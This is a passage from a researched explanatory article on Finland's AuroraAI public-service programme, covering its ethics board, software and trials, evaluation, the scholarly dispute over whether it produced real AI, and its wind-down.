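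The timing of the board caused suspicion. Leikas and colleagues say it began two years after the programme's official start, apparently counting from the preliminary study in 2018. Counting from the formal start in January 2020, the delay was less than a year. By the time the board began, the programme had mostly settled its concept, vision and technical plans. Leikas and colleagues questioned whether the board could still change the programme's aims, and they report that people openly suspected "ethics washing", the use of an ethics body to make a project look responsible without altering it.

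The board's members learned from one another, and Leikas and colleagues valued it as a place where people from different fields could think through problems together. But its secretary came from DVV, the agency that was building the core of the network, and its final report came too late to shape the programme. Because the board met in private, outsiders also had little chance to see which of its recommendations the programme's leaders accepted or ignored.

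## What was built, and how it was judged

By the end of 2022 the programme had finished several pieces of software, though they did much less than the plans had described. DVV made the parts that worked in the background, which Ruostetsaari lists in the final report:

- a recommendation engine, which suggested services to fit a user's situation or need;
- AuroraAPI, the network's common interface;
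- the AuroraAI account, which managed users' profiles without gathering them in one place, since each service kept its own data about a person and the account showed other services where to ask for it;
- a text checker to improve the entries in the Finnish Service Catalogue, the national database in which organisations describe their services.

DigiFinland spent about €3.6 million on a chatbot and a questionnaire tool in 2021 and 2022. It hired two software companies, Gofore for the chatbot and Siili Solutions for the questionnaire tool. *Ihmiskeskeisen tietojohtamisen kokonaisratkaisu* (Alanne, 2023), DigiFinland's final report on its share of the work, calls both products "application factories" because developers could use them to make new chatbots and questionnaires from templates.

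The chatbots ran on Rasa, an open-source toolkit. Staff gave each bot examples of how people might ask for something, and the bot learned to recognise the same request worded differently and respond with prepared content. The questionnaire tool consisted of MMK Peli ("game"), which asked about the user's situation in a slightly playful format, and MMK Koti ("home"), which displayed the recommended services.

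### How the engine chose services

Neither Ruostetsaari nor Alanne explains how the engine ranked services, although the whole idea depended on this step. They do say that its inputs included entries in the Service Catalogue, so a useful service with a poor or outdated description was less likely to come up. For this reason, DigiFinland repeatedly asked its partners to update their entries.

The plans of the Prison and Probation Service, one of DigiFinland's first paying customers, show most clearly how survey answers would lead to recommendations. A prisoner would fill in the adult version of 3X10D, the survey behind "How am I doing?". The home view would then show feedback on the answers and suggestions from DVV's engine, using groups of services that the Prison and Probation Service had put together. The Service was also interested in lists of permitted and forbidden services. These would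 have let each organisation exclude services it did not trust, which would have partly addressed the worry among healthcare providers about a state system recommending crystal healing.

In January 2023, after the programme had ended, Alanne wrote that AuroraAI's machine-learning service network, one of its central aims, was still unfinished. He thought realising the vision would take years and broad investment led by the state.

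### The trials

DigiFinland and its partners worked on nine chatbots and four "How am I doing?" applications. Two of the chatbots and three of the applications reached trial use.

Both chatbots belonged to the city of Kuopio. Kupotti answered questions for the city's business service, and Laina did so for its libraries. Three more bots, including ones for the Deaconess Institute and the youth charity Aseman Lapset, had enough training material to start a trial later. DigiFinland measured the bots by how many kinds of request they could recognise and how many example phrases staff had given them. These figures show how much work had gone into a bot, but not whether anyone got a useful answer. Alanne suggests counting failed and abandoned conversations once the bots have matured.

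The Lutheran Church ran two of the questionnaire trials. Several hundred teenagers used Mun Ripari ("My Confirmation Camp") in 2022, and parish groups for the bereaved tried Surupolkuni ("My Path of Grief").

The third trial was apparently the one in Tampere for young people who carry too much responsibility for a parent or someone else close to them. It came closest to the original idea of organisations acting together around one person's situation. The questionnaire assessed whether the young person needed a service voucher, and the home view directed them to help from the city's partners, including charities and companies. The digital vouchers used technology from Kela, the benefits agency. Ruostetsaari reports that the trial proved an outside payment system could work with services in the network. He does not report how many young people received a voucher or whether the help benefited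 them.

Some other experiments never reached real users, and DigiFinland had to limit them to imaginary cases and tests.

DigiFinland had worked with its partners without formal contracts. It supplied the technology for free, and they supplied the users and the content. This let everyone start quickly, but partners could withdraw staff whenever another project needed them. The arrangement caused a bigger problem at the end, when the partners could not simply become paying customers because of their legal relationship with DigiFinland. The evaluators also noted that DigiFinland could sell only to the state, so municipalities would have to adapt the open-source code themselves. The counties responsible for health and social services became part-owners of DigiFinland in 2023, which made them possible customers, but they were busy setting themselves up.

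On 31 December 2022 DigiFinland stopped supporting the partners' applications. It gave the partners their content, published the source code under a licence that allowed commercial use, and encouraged them to hire developers and carry on. This was a lot to ask of a charity or a parish. DigiFinland had no money to maintain the published code and did not promise to keep it up to date.

The company had rated a delay in turning the software into a business as its most serious risk, and this partly came true. When the programme ended, the company had two orders: the prison project and a Finnish-language chatbot for the National Police Board that would answer questions about passports and identity cards. Both projects continued into spring 2023.

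### The official evaluation

The Ministry of Finance hired evaluators in autumn 2021 to carry out two assessments. The first, an interim review delivered in January 2022, was meant to help the ministry plan the programme's final year. The evaluators found that people considered the programme's aims important but had trouble interpreting some of them. They advised the ministry to finish the work under way, explain it better and discuss what should follow. They expected the team to achieve the aims, at least in broad terms, if it concentrated on these tasks.

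Owal Group and 4Front completed the final evaluation in February 2023. They studied documents, observed the work, used a survey, and interviewed the programme team, the organisations building the software and other interested parties. The findings below are those Ruostetsaari chose to include in his summary, which gives percentages but not the number of respondents.

The evaluators concluded that the programme had delivered the outputs the ministry required and had broadly met its goals. But they noted that because the goals were so general, it was easier to say that the programme had advanced them than to say how much it had achieved in concrete terms.

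The survey results were favourable, though not overwhelmingly so:

- Three in four respondents thought the programme was progressive and its solutions innovative.
- More than 80% thought it had at least some effect on organisations' skills and on the possibilities for cooperation between them.
- 59% thought its leaders had managed it clearly and with determination.
- About 60% thought it had communicated clearly about its content, progress and results.
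- Just over half thought its activities were comprehensive, well chosen and well timed.

All these questions concern how the programme looked to people who knew it. Räisänen (2025) says in *Making a show of it* that the questionnaire went to selected participants and allies. If so, 59% approval of the leadership is rather modest, and even the higher figures are weak evidence of what an outsider would have thought.

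The evaluators also criticised the programme's weak management structure and slow start. Few people outside the core group knew what it was doing or what it had produced. Large and medium-sized cities took part willingly, but the programme gave municipalities too few resources for their role.

Developers had based some technical choices on assumptions about what services would need. The evaluators thought the mostly successful trials had proved these choices right. But the trials also showed that more development was needed, and the team had little time or money for it. The programme had also left out strong electronic identification, a secure login that confirms a user's identity to an authority. The evaluators thought this might have made the results less useful to officials. Without identification, a chatbot can explain how to renew a passport but cannot look up the user's application.

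The evaluators presented their work at the steering group's last meeting. According to the Finnish Ministry of Finance's minutes, members thanked them but wanted more concrete findings that could help a programme improve while it was still running. The members nevertheless considered AuroraAI a success.

### Did the programme produce any AI?

Tupasela, by contrast, writes that AuroraAI never produced an AI-driven system, and that a consulting company developed and suggested some basic functions that never came into operation. He also reports that one of the main companies withdrew because it could not tell what it was supposed to produce.

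He attributes this partly to the conflict between privacy and usefulness, which had also troubled the ethics board. He says it became clear very early that accurate recommendations were either impossible to put into practice or too general to help anyone.

Tupasela based his article on his experience on the ethics board and on documents such as reports, slides and meeting notes. These sources are good evidence of what the programme promised and how vaguely it described its technology, but weaker evidence about the software, which he does not describe testing.

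Räisänen's 2023 post for FCAI, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, is the best account of the software in use. He found the AuroraAI network working only as a kind of plug-in for Zekki, a website where teenagers and young adults answer ten questions about their wellbeing. Social workers had compiled Zekki's ordinary suggestions by hand. In some larger municipalities, such as Helsinki and Oulu, the site added recommendations from AuroraAI. AuroraAI recommended only outreach youth work, however users answered the questions.

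An engine existed and the public could use it, so Tupasela's claim is too strong if he means that nothing was ever in operation. But the engine always referred users to the youth workers, and a fixed link would have done the same. Räisänen does not explain why the answer never varied. Too few suitable services may have joined the network, since fewer pilots took part than the ministry had hoped, or the matching itself may have been poor.

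Two of the programme's chatbots reached trial use. They learned to recognise requests from examples, which is AI in the ordinary sense of the word, so the programme did produce some AI. But companies already sold similar chatbots, and showing that a library could have one did not require a national programme. Tupasela also makes a narrower claim, that the programme produced no public pilot that outsiders could examine and in which AI combined different sources of data. This claim is much better supported. The Tampere trial linked several organisations, but neither final report shows AI combining their data to work out what a young person needed.

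Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the programme had to do to succeed. The ministry's appointment decision required a network that organisations could adopt by the end of 2022, but set no minimum number of adopters and no standard for the quality of the recommendations. The evaluators' finding that the programme met this goal therefore doesn't show that the network was widely adopted or that its recommendations were good. It is consistent with Räisänen's finding, less than a year later, of a single plug-in with a single recommendation.

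Neither side has evidence about whether the software improved anyone's life. The evaluation, as Ruostetsaari summarises it, does not compare people who used the recommendations with people who did not, or count how many followed the advice. Alanne expected that the network's effects could not be assessed until later years. The ministry commissioned a cost-benefit analysis, but its main lesson, according to Ruostetsaari, was that the benefits would depend heavily on how many organisations used the software and on further development after the programme.

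At the panel discussion in November 2023, an audience member asked what the network had cost and what it had achieved in practice. The ministry answered that the technology had cost €10 million and that the results were available online. Ruostetsaari described the programme there as an experiment whose main results were findings about the legal limits on how governments in the EU can use data. Those findings may well be valuable, but they are very different from the three tasks in the appointment decision.

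### The argument about "empty innovation"

In his 2025 article, Räisänen asks how AuroraAI could be judged a success when, in his view, its technology "never came to be". He studies four public events at which the ministry presented the programme, and argues that the ministry built up an appearance of innovation and that many people had reasons to go along with it. He borrows the term "empty innovation" for activity that looks innovative but has no real content.

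In October 2019, the ministry showed a two-minute film about a baker nearing retirement and his daughter, about to graduate from culinary school. Both consult AuroraAI on their phones, and it recommends that she take over the family bakery. The film mixed science-fiction effects with a fairly ordinary phone app, and Räisänen argues that this made it hard to hold the ministry to any particular promise.

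Räisänen's strongest example is the second event, an online broadcast in September 2021. The host assured viewers that the demonstration they were about to see was real and not marketing hype. It showed a simulated phone on which a user moved between wellbeing services on a map. Räisänen concluded that it was only a mock-up made with an interface design tool. One service appeared only as a page with its logo. When a viewer asked where the AI was, the panel replied that it was not very visible yet and that there would be more of it once more services and users had joined.

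In the ministry's own feedback survey on the same event, by contrast, 88% of participants said it had improved their understanding of the AuroraAI network, Ruostetsaari reports. If Räisänen is right about the mock-up, those participants felt better informed about a system they had not seen working. This is a good reason to be careful with the evaluation's survey too, since it also relied largely on impressions.

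The third event, in June 2022, showed almost nothing of the network. Speakers, including the responsible minister, vouched for it but talked mainly about human-centric reform. The last event, that November, was set in a computer-generated city where panellists appeared to arrive by tram, though all of them were in one studio. By then "AuroraAI" had become a name for the project as a whole. One participant, whose project had benefited from the ministry's support, told Räisänen, "Of course, this AI stuff is bullshit, but it's the spirit of the time."

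The article is persuasive about how the ministry presented its work, and it helps explain why participants could think well of a programme whose results they found hard to name. But it cannot establish what DVV and DigiFinland had built by the end of 2022. It is normal in software development to show a mock-up more than a year before the deadline, but not to tell the audience that it is real. Räisänen's claim that the technology never came to be is also hard to reconcile with his earlier description of the Zekki plug-in. The claim is more defensible if he means the AI adviser in the film.

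He also gives little credit to the parts of the programme that did not involve AI. Everyone the evaluators interviewed praised its openness, and some said it gave important support to staff who were often alone in their organisations in trying to work this way. Even Tupasela says AuroraAI succeeded in encouraging agencies to look together for better ways to provide services.

### What became of it

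In February 2023 the ministry expected DVV to maintain and develop the core software components as part of its normal work, with leftover programme money covering the first year. The evaluators had warned that all the outputs needed further money and promotion to be used. They also wanted a reform programme to spread the human-centric way of working across the whole public sector, after a trial in one or more branches of government.

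Support for the software ended in 2023. In his post for FCAI, Räisänen reports an October announcement that maintenance would end and the network would go offline at the end of December. Kopponen and his co-authors describe the network as ready to join thousands of services in a 2024 handbook chapter, which therefore appeared after the network's planned closure date. The published code could still be useful to others, but neither Räisänen nor Tupasela mentions anyone adopting it.

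The idea of life events had better prospects than the network, and passed to Finland's Digital Compass, the national digital strategy, which aims to digitalise and automate groups of services around life events and business events. The evaluators recommended that the government reuse AuroraAI's technology for this. In November 2022 the Ministry of Finance invited suggestions for services to include, and the ministry says it had received 51 from 37 organisations by the end of January. Officials planned to study the law, costs and technical infrastructure in spring 2023, then propose a new programme to the next government, which would choose where to start.

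Finnish work on AI in public services has become more modest. Tupasela points to a network led by the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, in which authorities, companies and researchers are testing almost a dozen tools, including translation services and systems that support medical decisions. Each performs a specific task in a field whose experts can judge the results. He says officials working on digital services still describe AuroraAI as a pioneering project in their presentations.
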